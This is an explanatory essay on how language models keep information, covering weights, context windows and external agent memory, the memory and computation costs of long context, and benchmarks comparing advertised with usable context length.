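# Memory and long context in language models as a factor in AI progress

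## Where a language model keeps information

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, computing at each step which token is likely to come next. A token is about three quarters of an English word. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on language models. To compute the next token, a model can use only its weights and its context. The model can use information stored elsewhere only after something copies it into the context.

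The weights are the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed after the developer releases the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model. In practice, this is the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied and the model's own earlier output. The context window is the largest context the developer says the model accepts. External memory is any notes, logs or databases outside the model that software can read back into its context.

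Much of the recent interest in memory comes from agents. An agent is a model running in a loop. It issues a command, such as a web search or a file edit, receives the result, and issues the next command. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and prompts and manages what goes into the context. A session is one stretch of work that starts from a fresh context.

### One fact in three places

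Teaching slides from UT Austin give an example of the mundane facts that come up at work. On Windows, one build of git (a program for tracking versions of files) prints a folder's address in a form that the programming language Python misreads, so Python looks for a folder that does not exist. A programmer and an agent spend forty minutes on this bug, with one wrong fix and one revert.

The fact may already have been in the model's weights, since programmers complain about such bugs in public and developers train models on web text. In training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), a study of the early models BERT and GPT-2, found that models that had already gone through large-scale training still forgot new facts at first, but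 retained them much better after repeated exposure. A model is therefore more likely to retain information about a bug that thousands of people have described than about one that somebody mentioned once. Information in the weights lasts as long as the model stays in service, and every user shares it. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* estimates that the weights hold more than a person could learn in several lifetimes, which is vague but plausible.

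Suppose instead that the programmer types the explanation into the conversation. The fact is now in the context, and the model can use it after a single mention, with no training. It shares limited space with everything else in the context. A 300-page book is 128,000 tokens by the essay's estimate, and some models now accept a million tokens or more. The fact stays until the session ends or until the harness performs compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary and may drop the detail. The explanation is available only in that conversation, though the same model may be serving thousands of other people at that moment.

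The programmer could also have the agent write a line about the bug in a file of project guidance, which the harness loads into the context next week. The line lasts until someone deletes it, and only disk space limits the size of such a store. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model some 350,000 internal documents from a software company. They came to about 420 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 420 times. A model has to read selectively from a store this large, usually through retrieval, in which software searches the store and places the best matches in the context.

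Where an external memory is stored determines who shares it. In the UT Austin slides, a note in one laptop's private memory is available only to the agent on that laptop, while a line in the project's files is available to everyone who copies the project, including people who use another company's agent. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes similar options for firms, with a read-only store for the whole organisation and a store for each user that agents can also write to. These stores are also easy to correct. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, developers can edit each entry directly, and every change saves a version they can restore. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, counts this as an advantage over changing the weights, where a mistake is harder to find and undo.

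### Why nothing carries over by itself

When the story in the slides resumes on Wednesday, the project is the same, but the agent's context is empty and holds nothing of what it and the programmer discovered in forty minutes of work together. The programmer asks for a small addition, and the agent again writes a line that takes the folder's address from git.

Producing text uses the weights without changing them. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as updating at two extreme rates. Attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to the earlier ones, adapts with every token and keeps nothing once the context is gone. The feedforward layers, where the paper locates the model's long-term knowledge, do not change after training. Information in both the context and the weights can affect the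 output, but nothing moves from the context into the weights.

Even within a single conversation, a language model relies on other software to keep track of what was said. Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory*, a guide for developers, describes a call to a model as stateless, meaning that the model starts each call with no record of earlier ones. The surrounding program stores the messages and the results of any commands, and supplies them again when the user asks the next question. Microsoft (2026) compares the context window to a computer's RAM, which clears on restart, and a database of past sessions to its disk. The database in its example covers more than 400 sessions over several months, and a small program can fetch one fact from it using about 50 tokens.

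Behrouz and colleagues compare a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. The old memories correspond to what training put into the model's weights, the short window of the present that the person still has corresponds to what fits in the model's context, and the onset of the disorder corresponds to the end of training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) makes the same comparison. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* extends it to the remedy, comparing external memory to the diaries, notebooks and whiteboards that patients keep and reread after each reset.

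The comparison with amnesia works well for facts and less well for skills. *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reviews early research showing that people with amnesia can still learn skills when their recollection fails. A patient may improve with practice and have no memory of practising. A model with frozen weights does not improve in that way, but it can work with the text of a whole book in its context, which is far more than any patient can keep in mind. The model's inability to form lasting memories is also optional in a sense, because its developer can resume training at any time. Doing so costs money and risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when training on new material changes the weights.

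### Storing, finding and getting better

People say a system "remembers" if it has stored a fact, if it recalls the fact when needed, or if it does a job better than it did last month. These are separate abilities, and some recent experiments distinguish between them.

Continual-ARC is a benchmark that tests whether agents improve through experience. Lorica, who draws on it and on Anthropic's work, reports on an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle. Before seeing each puzzle, the framework automatically selected six entries from its memory. The right rule was available on 154 occasions when a puzzle came back, but it reached the context on only 40 of them, about a quarter. A larger memory would not have helped, because the framework chose the entries before knowing the task.

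Finding a stored fact doesn't always help an agent. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The first agent was probably misled by old entries that stayed in the store next to the new ones.

Getting better at a task is harder to establish than either. Lorica suggests comparing the agent with an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks, as familiar work comes back. That test shows whether memory helps at all, but not whether the agent has gained a skill, because a stored procedure may save work on a recurring job without helping with an unfamiliar one. Testing for skill requires new problems. In one experiment that Lorica describes, researchers trained the weights (also called parameters) of a fairly small,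 9-billion-parameter model with guidance from a stronger one. With two users sharing the learner, its success rate on unseen puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%. The model had no stored solutions to those puzzles, so the gain must be skill of some kind, though part of it was skill at operating the agent framework. Because a stronger model supplied the guidance, the result is little evidence of how far a model could get on its own experience.

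Psychologists similarly distinguish declarative memory, for facts and events, from non-declarative memory, for skills and habits. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. It proposes a design that keeps facts and events in a store outside the main model and general skills in the weights.

### Three hard cases

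When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, software has typically condensed past conversations into a profile of the user and inserted it at the start of the new conversation. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports that Anthropic turns this feature on by default and lets users view, edit and delete what it has saved. If a user deletes the entry containing their name, the chatbot no longer has the name unless it appears elsewhere in the context. This is memory in the sense of storage and retrieval. The chatbot has improved only at addressing this user, though one could call that learning because the system has acquired a fact.

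Suppose an agent takes over a project and finds a 900-page log from its predecessor. At 300 pages per 128,000 tokens, the log is about 384,000 tokens long, which is too long for a context window of 200,000 tokens but fits in one of a million. The log is a form of memory whether or not the new agent learns from it. If reading it improves the agent's work, that is in-context learning, which means doing a task better because of examples or instructions in the context, with the weights unchanged. The improvement ends with the session, so the next agent has to read the log again.

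A long log may also be a poor one. In a test that Portfolio reports, Anthropic had two of its models play the video game *Pokémon Red* for about ten thousand steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, wrote close to a million characters of notes in more than 400 files and won one badge. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, wrote a little over 40,000 characters in ten files and won four. The newer model is stronger in most other ways and might have won more badges even with worse notes, so the test does not isolate the effect of the notes. It does show that taking far more notes was not enough for the older model to keep up.

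Finally, imagine a developer that retrains its model every month on its users' conversations. This changes the weights, and if the model then handles new requests better, almost everyone would call that learning. But it would work poorly as memory. A remark that one user made only once might leave no usable trace. New sessions couldn't use something said on the second of the month until the next update, unless it was saved in a file. Anything the model did retain would be available to all its users, which the person who said it may not want. The design that Dorovatas and colleagues propose includes rare updates of this type for general improvement and leaves the recall of particular items to the external store.

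Some of the disagreement about such cases is over the definition of memory. Behrouz and colleagues place long-term memory in the weights, while Dorovatas and colleagues place it in a separate module outside the core model. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises Anthropic's account of agent memory. Anthropic defines it as what a model gains from experience and keeps between sessions, and explicitly excludes changes to the weights, in-context learning and compaction. By that definition the monthly retraining is not agent memory, but for Behrouz and colleagues it is the only one of the three cases that involves long-term memory.

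People also disagree about whether the learner is the model or the whole system around it. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) writes an agent's capability as a sum of model, harness, memory, environment and evolution. On this view, an agent with a good log has learned, because the whole system now performs better. Someone who looks only at the model would say that nothing has changed. Choosing a definition doesn't settle the factual question of whether a frozen model with good notes can acquire everything that a changing one could. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives arguments for both answers. Large contexts with good retrieval may be enough for any practical purpose, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But learning from the context probably recombines concepts the model already has, and forming new ones may require a change to the weights.

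The question for everything that follows is which limits on what models can do come from memory. It matters because some researchers hold that the lack of lasting memory is the main obstacle to general AI. A rough test for any single failure is to put the missing information in the context and try again. If the model now succeeds, the problem was storage or retrieval, and better memory would fix it. If it still fails with everything relevant in the context, a larger store will not help, though practice that changed the weights might. The test is hard to apply to skills, because nobody can paste a month of practice into a prompt.

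## What long context costs in memory and computation

Putting a missing fact into the context requires no training, but the computer has to store data for every token in the context and do extra arithmetic over all of them each time the model produces another token. In the original transformer, both the storage and the arithmetic increase with the length of the context, so an agent that keeps a month of work in its context is far more expensive to run than one that keeps an hour.

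### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents.

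To process the current token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token so far. (A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.) This gives one score per token. The model divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of a key, and turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight:

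$$\text{output} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

In the git bug example, when the agent writes a line that uses the folder's address, the query at that point can match the keys of the programmer's explanation from forty minutes earlier. The output then carries information from the explanation's values. Each layer runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices.

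The model compares each token of a prompt with itself and every earlier token, so the thousandth token needs a thousand dot products per head. A prompt of n tokens needs n(n+1)/2 in total, or about half of n squared, so a prompt ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much attention arithmetic. Generating output takes less computation per step. For each new token, the model compares one new query with n keys, so the computation is proportional to the length so far.

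That is only true because the software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which do not change when later tokens arrive, in a store called the KV cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, treats the quadratic growth in computation as the main obstacle to very long contexts. This growth is also an obstacle to long reasoning, because a model's own reasoning goes into its context.

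### The costs for one model

The size of the KV cache follows from a model's dimensions:

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

The factor of 2 accounts for each head storing both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has published dimensions: 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128, and 2 bytes per number. Multiplying these together and then by the factor of 2 gives 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB, per token. A token is about four characters of text, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger than the text it represents.

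To process a new token, each of the model's 64 query heads per layer does about 256 operations per earlier token to compute the score and another 256 to add in the value. Over all heads and layers, this comes to 2.6 million operations per earlier token. The rest of the model does about two operations per weight, or 140 billion per new token, regardless of context length. Attention therefore takes as much computation as the rest of the model at a context of roughly 53,000 tokens.

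| Context length | KV cache | Attention, operations per new token | Rest of the model, operations per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.6 GB | 21 billion | 140 billion |
| 53,000 | 17 GB | 139 billion | 140 billion |
| 128,000 | 42 GB | 336 billion | 140 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 2,600 billion | 140 billion |

All of these figures are calculated from the model's dimensions, not measured. The last row is hypothetical, because Llama 3.1 accepts at most 128,000 tokens. The crossover comes later when the model is reading a prompt, at about 107,000 tokens, because the average token attends to only half of the prompt.

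Memory is often a tighter limit than computation. The weights of this model take 140 GB, and one copy serves every user on the machine, but each conversation needs its own cache. Four conversations of 128,000 tokens take 168 GB, more than the weights. The processor also has to read a conversation's whole cache from memory for each new token, so moving the data can limit speed even when the processor can handle the arithmetic.

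### How developers lengthened the window

Better software has reduced the memory needed to compute attention. A straightforward program stores the full table of scores between all pairs of tokens. For 128,000 tokens, that table would take about 33 GB for a single head in a single layer. FlashAttention and similar programs work through the table in small blocks and keep only running totals, so they never store all of it. The result is the same up to rounding. Memory use grows in proportion to length instead of its square, though the number of operations still grows with the square.

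The way models represent word order also changed. Attention alone ignores order, because rearranging the key-value pairs doesn't change the sum. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which treats each query or key as a set of number pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query at position m rotates by mθ and a key at position n rotates by nθ, their dot product depends on position only through m − n. Some pairs rotate quickly and distinguish neighbouring words, while others rotate slowly and distinguish distant passages.

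When a model is trained on short texts, the slow pairs turn through only part of a circle. In a longer text they reach angles that never came up in training, and the model's output can become incoherent. Developers fix this by rescaling the positions. If they divide every position by eight, a model trained on 4,000 tokens can read 32,000 while the angles stay within the range covered in training. But neighbouring words are then only an eighth of a step apart and harder to distinguish, so more refined versions mainly slow down the slow pairs and leave the fast ones unchanged.

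The model then needs some training at the new length. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and one million, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Starting with short sequences saves computation. Long texts are also scarcer than short ones, and the company made a particular effort to collect scientific papers and technical reports. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company's next model started at 64,000 tokens and moved to one million after about three quarters of its training.

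### Whether longer training windows make better models

Training on longer contexts gives a model more evidence for each prediction, but Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Information Abundance Paradox* that it can also hurt. When the relevant information is already in the context, the model can predict the next token by looking it up, so training does less to store that information in the weights.

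One study trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million weights, on 10 billion tokens from long books, varying only the length of the training window within each size. Scores on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions without supporting text rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens. This pattern held at all four sizes. Longer windows used more computation for the same number of tokens, so a shortage of computation can't explain the decline.

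A second experiment tested the explanation more directly. Uzunoglu and colleagues took existing models of up to 14 billion weights and trained them further on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the relevant field. With more relevant documents in training, the models did better when a test question came with helpful documents. They did worse when it came with none, and worse again when the documents supported a wrong answer. Training only the feedforward layers helped the models do better without documents, while training only attention made them rely more heavily on whatever documents they had.

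The paper also proves that a longer window never raises the minimum information a model's weights must hold to reach a given accuracy, and may lower it, because the model can always ignore the extra text and behave like one with a short window. The proof does not show that training will find a solution that stores less. In the paper's toy tasks, the effect appeared for operations on bits and strings but not for arithmetic modulo ten.

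The fine-tuning result is the more convincing of the two. The largest model the team trained from scratch was almost a hundred times smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, and each one kept a single window length throughout training, unlike DeepSeek's models. The test questions were also short, which probably favours short training windows, as the team partly accepts. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that a model never trained on sequences shorter than 64,000 tokens roughly matched the world knowledge of a predecessor with three times as many weights. Better data may explain that, and DeepSeek did not publish a short-window version for comparison. Long training windows evidently don't stop a large model from learning facts, but nobody has shown that they have no downside.

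### Storing less for each token

Developers can shrink the KV cache by making each entry smaller, keeping fewer entries, or storing entries for fewer layers, and combining these methods multiplies the savings.

Llama 3.1 70B already makes its cache entries smaller by having its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, a method known as grouped-query attention. With 64 separate sets, the cache would be 2.6 MB per token. DeepSeek's earlier models used multi-head latent attention, which stores one short vector per token that all the heads share. Storing numbers with fewer bits also shrinks the cache. DeepSeek went from 16 bits to mostly 8 in V4, and to 4 for most of the cache in V4.1-Flash. Sharing reduces the variety between heads, and fewer bits mean more rounding. DeepSeek kept the entries for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because rounding affected them more.

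DeepSeek-V4 keeps fewer cache entries by merging neighbouring tokens. Some layers combine every 4 tokens into one entry and others combine every 128, using a weighted average with learned weights. An average of 128 tokens cannot preserve every word, so each layer also keeps the last 128 tokens unmerged. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the resulting cache at about 2% of the size a common design needs at a million tokens. That design has the same number of KV heads, head dimension and precision as Llama 3.1 70B.

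V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache further by sharing entries between layers. Only 4 of its 40 layers compute and store entries for the whole context, and most of the others reuse them. Its cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model needed and, by our calculation, 368 times less than Llama 3.1 70B needs. At this rate, a million tokens take 0.89 GB. A billion tokens, a length some people consider too expensive, would take 890 GB, though the model's context limit is far shorter.

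It is hard to say how much this compression reduces quality. V4.1-Flash scored higher than V4-Flash on nearly every test that DeepSeek reports for both, but it has almost twice as many weights and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. These advantages could hide a loss of quality from the smaller cache.

### Reading less of the context

Even with a smaller cache, a model compares each query with every entry unless it uses sparse attention. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 merge every four tokens into one cache entry. In these layers, a small component called the indexer gives each entry a rough score, using short vectors of 4-bit numbers. The model then runs full attention on only the highest-scoring entries, 1,024 of them in the larger V4-Pro. At a million tokens, that is about 0.4% of the 250,000 entries in each layer. Other layers merge every 128 tokens, which leaves fewer than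 8,000 entries, and the model attends to all of them.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro at that length needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. V3.2 was itself a sparse model, so the saving over ordinary attention is larger. The indexer still scores the whole context, so computation per token keeps growing with length, though slowly. V4.1-Flash reduces this scoring too. In the upper half of the network, the first indexer scans the whole context and shortlists up to 16,384 positions, and the later indexers search only those. Going from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises its computation per new token by a quarter, compared with a roughly nineteenfold increase for Llama 3.1 70B by the arithmetic above.

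The indexer may miss something the model needs. This would resemble the failure of the agent framework that had the right rule in its memory but usually didn't select it, except that it would happen inside the network, where a user can't see it. A task that depends on many scattered details, such as counting every mention of a minor character in a novel, seems more vulnerable to this than one that depends on a single passage. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that selection errors could reduce the model's abilities in cases it has not tested, though it had seen no systematic loss in the cases it had tested.

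### Fixed-size states and copying

Linear attention avoids the growing cache altogether. Suppose the model skips the step that turns scores into weights and multiplies each value by its raw score. The sum then rearranges:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j = q\,S_n, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1} + k_n^{\top} v_n$$

The model needs only the matrix S from earlier tokens, and it updates S once per token. With a head dimension of 128, S contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens, and it stays that size however long the text is. State-space layers, another alternative to attention, also carry a fixed-size state from token to token, as do designs such as Titans that adjust a small network's weights as they process text.

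The drawback is that everything stored has to share one matrix. At most 128 keys of length 128 can be at right angles to one another, so with more keys than that, looking up one value also brings back parts of others. DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention, reduces this problem by correcting what the matrix already returns for a key instead of just adding to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MSA*, call such states lossy and expect them to degrade badly at extreme lengths, but they don't prove this.

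A counting argument proves that a model with a fixed-size state cannot accurately copy every text beyond a certain length. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the size DeepSeek-V4 uses, each token can carry about 17 bits, so there are about 2^(17n) possible texts of n tokens. A state of B bits can take only 2^B values. Once 17n is greater than B, at least two different texts must leave the model in the same state. If someone then asks for a copy, the model will produce the same output for both texts, so at least one copy must be wrong. Ordinary attention avoids this limit because its cache grows with the text.

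The limit from counting is high. A model with 64 such heads in each of 80 layers would have a state of about 168 MB, enough in principle for some 79 million arbitrary tokens, and for more tokens of real prose, which is easier to compress. Interference between keys should cause recall errors long before that, so the practical limit depends on what the model learns to keep. A loose summary may be enough for the plot of a novel but not for a password or the exact wording of a contract.

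Many developers therefore build hybrids. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses one layer of full attention for every three layers of linear attention. The full attention layers can still copy exact text, and the cache is about a quarter of the size it would be if every layer used full attention, but it still grows with length. In a test of finding facts planted in long text, Chen and colleagues found that the hybrid Qwen3-Next was nearly perfect up to 128,000 tokens and fell to 81% at a million. That drop is weak evidence against hybrids, because an ordinary model fell to 25% in the same test.

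### A hundred million tokens

Chen and colleagues wanted a memory on the scale of a human life. They took an old estimate that people retain about a billion bits and converted it to 200 to 300 million tokens, assuming 3 to 5 bits per token. Their design, Memory Sparse Attention, reaches 100 million tokens on two Nvidia A800 processors. With the same cache size per token as Llama 3.1 70B, that many tokens would need a cache of about 33 terabytes.

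The system reads each document separately and computes keys and values, plus a second set of keys used only for searching. It averages all of them over chunks of 64 tokens. The search keys for 100 million tokens take up about 56 GB, which fits on the two processors, and the system keeps the other keys and the values in the computer's ordinary memory. When a question arrives, the model compares it with every search key, picks the 16 documents with the best-matching chunks, and loads their averaged keys and values for attention. Position numbers restart from zero in each document, so they stay within the range covered in training, even though the model trained on contexts of only 64,000 tokens.

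The model writes out the identifiers of the documents it considers relevant rather than answering from the averages. The software then adds the documents' original text to the question, and the model can search again or answer. An AI judge scored its answers to a set of web search questions on a scale from 0 to 5, and its score fell only from 4.023 with 16,000 tokens of memory to 3.669 with 100 million. In a separate experiment with an earlier version of the model, removing the original text cut the average score by 37%.

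That last result suggests that the averaged memory is good for finding documents but much less good for reading them. The 100 million tokens are closer to a library with a well-trained search system than to a very large context window. The model still beat conventional retrieval systems built on the same base model, averaging 3.76 over nine sets of questions against 3.37 for the best of them. Some of that gain may come from its extra training on question answering, which those systems did not get. Because the system reads each document separately, nothing in the stored memory connects one document to another. Chen and colleagues say that the method struggles when the evidence is spread over closely linked documents. An agent's record of a long project often contains such links, since a decision in March may make sense only in light of a failure in January.

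### Reusing what the model has already read

Agents can also use a lot of computation because the harness has to resend the whole history with every call. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens. If the model processed the full history from scratch at every call, it would process about 5 million tokens in total for a history of 100,000 tokens.

Prompt caching avoids most of this computation. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if a new prompt begins exactly like an old one, the developer can load the stored cache for the shared part and compute only what is new. In the example, the model then processes 100,000 tokens instead of 5 million. This lets developers charge less for cached input than for new input. The model still has to attend to the cached tokens when it produces output, so a long history still adds computation.

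A model can reuse cached computation only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt. If a harness changes one line near the top, perhaps to update the date or insert a newly retrieved memory, the model must recompute everything after that line. Compaction has the same effect, because the summary replaces the cached text. A harness that reorganises the context to help the model may therefore increase the computation needed for the next call.

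DeepSeek stores its caches on disk. For V4.1-Flash, it keeps the main part for at least 72 hours, but the detailed entries for the most recent tokens for only a few minutes, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. If a user returns after those entries are gone, the system rebuilds them approximately by rereading the last 128 tokens, whereas an exact rebuild could require rereading about 5,000. The approximation slightly changes the model's internal state, which DeepSeek says barely affects the quality of its answers. Most prompt tokens also pass through only the lower half of the network, which nearly halves the computation needed to read new input.

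By calculation, saving a 128,000-token conversation would take 42 GB for Llama 3.1 70B and about 114 MB for V4.1-Flash. The smaller size makes it practical for a developer to keep many conversations on disk for three days in case their users return.

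## Advertised and usable context length

Smaller caches and sparse attention have made very long context windows practical, but a model can accept a million tokens and still answer questions about them badly. The usable context length is the longest input at which a model reaches a stated accuracy on a stated task. This length varies by task and is often far shorter than the window the developer advertises.

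### Windows and accuracy up to mid-2025

Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, compared advertised and usable context lengths using data up to June 2025. The longest advertised context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023. Google's PaLM 2-M accepted 8,000 tokens in May 2023, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepted 10 million in April 2025. To assess usable length, Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy on two long-context benchmarks was 80%. For the best models, usable length rose more than 250-fold in nine months.

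| Model | Released | Advertised window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 | 2,530 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May version) | May 2025 | 1,000,000 | 25,747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

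OpenAI's o3 had a fiftieth of Llama 4 Scout's window and reached 80% accuracy on texts about 270 times as long.

The 250-fold figure depends heavily on one model. The best result in the data rose from 6,855 tokens in September 2024 to 876,930 in June 2025, a 128-fold increase, so the 250-fold figure presumably comes from a fitted trend. Without the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increase would be about 21-fold.

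The measure is also unstable. Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same March date in their names scored about 123,000 and 14,000 tokens on it. This can happen whenever accuracy declines slowly with length. If a model loses 2 percentage points each time the text doubles, a 6-point shift in all its scores, perhaps by chance, moves the length at which it falls below 80% by three doublings, or a factor of eight.

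A fixed threshold also mixes the effect of length with the difficulty of the questions. Llama 4 Scout's 464 tokens are about 350 words, too short for length to explain its failures. Letting a model reason before it answers also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4's length at 80% accuracy rises from 2,530 tokens to 10,562 in a second entry marked "8k", which probably means the model could use 8,000 tokens for reasoning.

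### What the tests ask of a model

The simplest test, called needle in a haystack, hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. The sentence might be "The spare key to the boathouse is under the blue pot", and the model is asked where the spare key is. The question repeats words from the sentence, and nothing else in the text resembles that sentence, so the model can succeed by matching words. *RULER* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added harder tasks, such as tracing a chain of references and combining scattered items. Many models advertised with context windows of 32,000 tokens or more did badly at 32,000 tokens.

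OpenAI's MRCR benchmark plants nearly identical items in a long conversation. For example, the user might request a poem about a lighthouse eight times, get a different poem each time, and then ask for the fifth one. All eight poems match the question about equally well, so the model has to work out their order as well as find them.

In GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, the model gets a long list of links between points and might have to name every point exactly three steps from point 17. If one line links 17 to 402 and another, many pages away, links 402 to 88, the model can't look for the second line until it has found the first, and missing one link makes the rest of that path wrong.

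*NoLiMa* (2025) removes the words that the question shares with the relevant passage. For example, the text might mention that Marta lives beside the Uffizi, and the question is which character has been to Florence. The model has to know from training that the Uffizi is in Florence, because the sentence about Marta does not say so. Most of the models in the original study lost at least half of their short-text accuracy by 32,000 tokens.

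The NoCha benchmark, from 2024, tests models on whole novels, using recent ones because models are unlikely to have learned their plots in training. Readers of each book wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false. One claim might be that the heroine forgives her brother before she learns who sent the letter, and the other that she forgives him afterwards. The model earns credit only if it judges both correctly, so random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Judging a claim often requires combining events from across the book rather than finding a single passage.

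Scores on these tests are not interchangeable. A model said to "handle a million tokens" may only be able to find a sentence that resembles the question.

### The newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its developer guide, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 128,000 are for output, leaving 922,000 for the prompt. DeepSeek's V4 models also take about a million tokens. These developers have not followed the earlier trend of 30-fold growth a year. If that trend had continued after Llama 4 Scout, the longest window would now be over a billion tokens.

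Accuracy within the window has improved a great deal. In the launch announcement, also titled OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports these scores on the eight-item version of MRCR:

| Length of text (tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have solved a long-standing problem with this result. That seems about right for this kind of task. But OpenAI designed the benchmark and ran the test itself, and it left the columns for Anthropic's and Google's models blank. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so developers can train on similar material. GPT-6.2 Astra has already succeeded Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page.

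Even 96.3% accuracy may be too low for some work. If a report depended on 50 separate facts from a long text, and a model had a 96.3% chance of getting each right, the model would get all 50 right only about 15% of the time. The facts in a real document would probably be easier to tell apart than eight poems about a lighthouse, but some would need interpretation.

### How different abilities decline

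The broadest independent test from 2026 is *ATLAS*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University. It covers 26 models, all from before Astra, at eight context lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to 1 million. It includes MRCR and GraphWalks, along with tests of combining scattered facts, finding documents that answer a question, sorting items from labelled examples, understanding code and recalling long conversations.

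For each ability, the benchmark averages the scores over the whole range of lengths:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{\ell_n-\ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i)+s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

Here s(ℓ) is the score at length ℓ. Each interval is weighted by its width in tokens, so in the average up to a million tokens, about half the weight falls between 512,000 and a million and only 12% below 128,000. The overall score combines three parts using a harmonic mean, which penalises a model that is weak in one of them. The parts are the basic operations, the practical tasks, and two sets of realistic questions at their original lengths.

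| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 26% |
| GLM-4.7 (without reasoning) | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

Most models' scores fell gradually up to 128,000 tokens, by a similar amount with each doubling of context length, but diverged beyond that. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens, while GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, fell from 30.1 at 128,000 to 7.0 at 256,000.

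Part of this split comes from truncation rather than from how well models read. When a text was longer than a model's window, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts 200,000 tokens, so it received only about a fifth of a million-token text. They acknowledge that the sudden drops reflect both this truncation and real weakness in the models.

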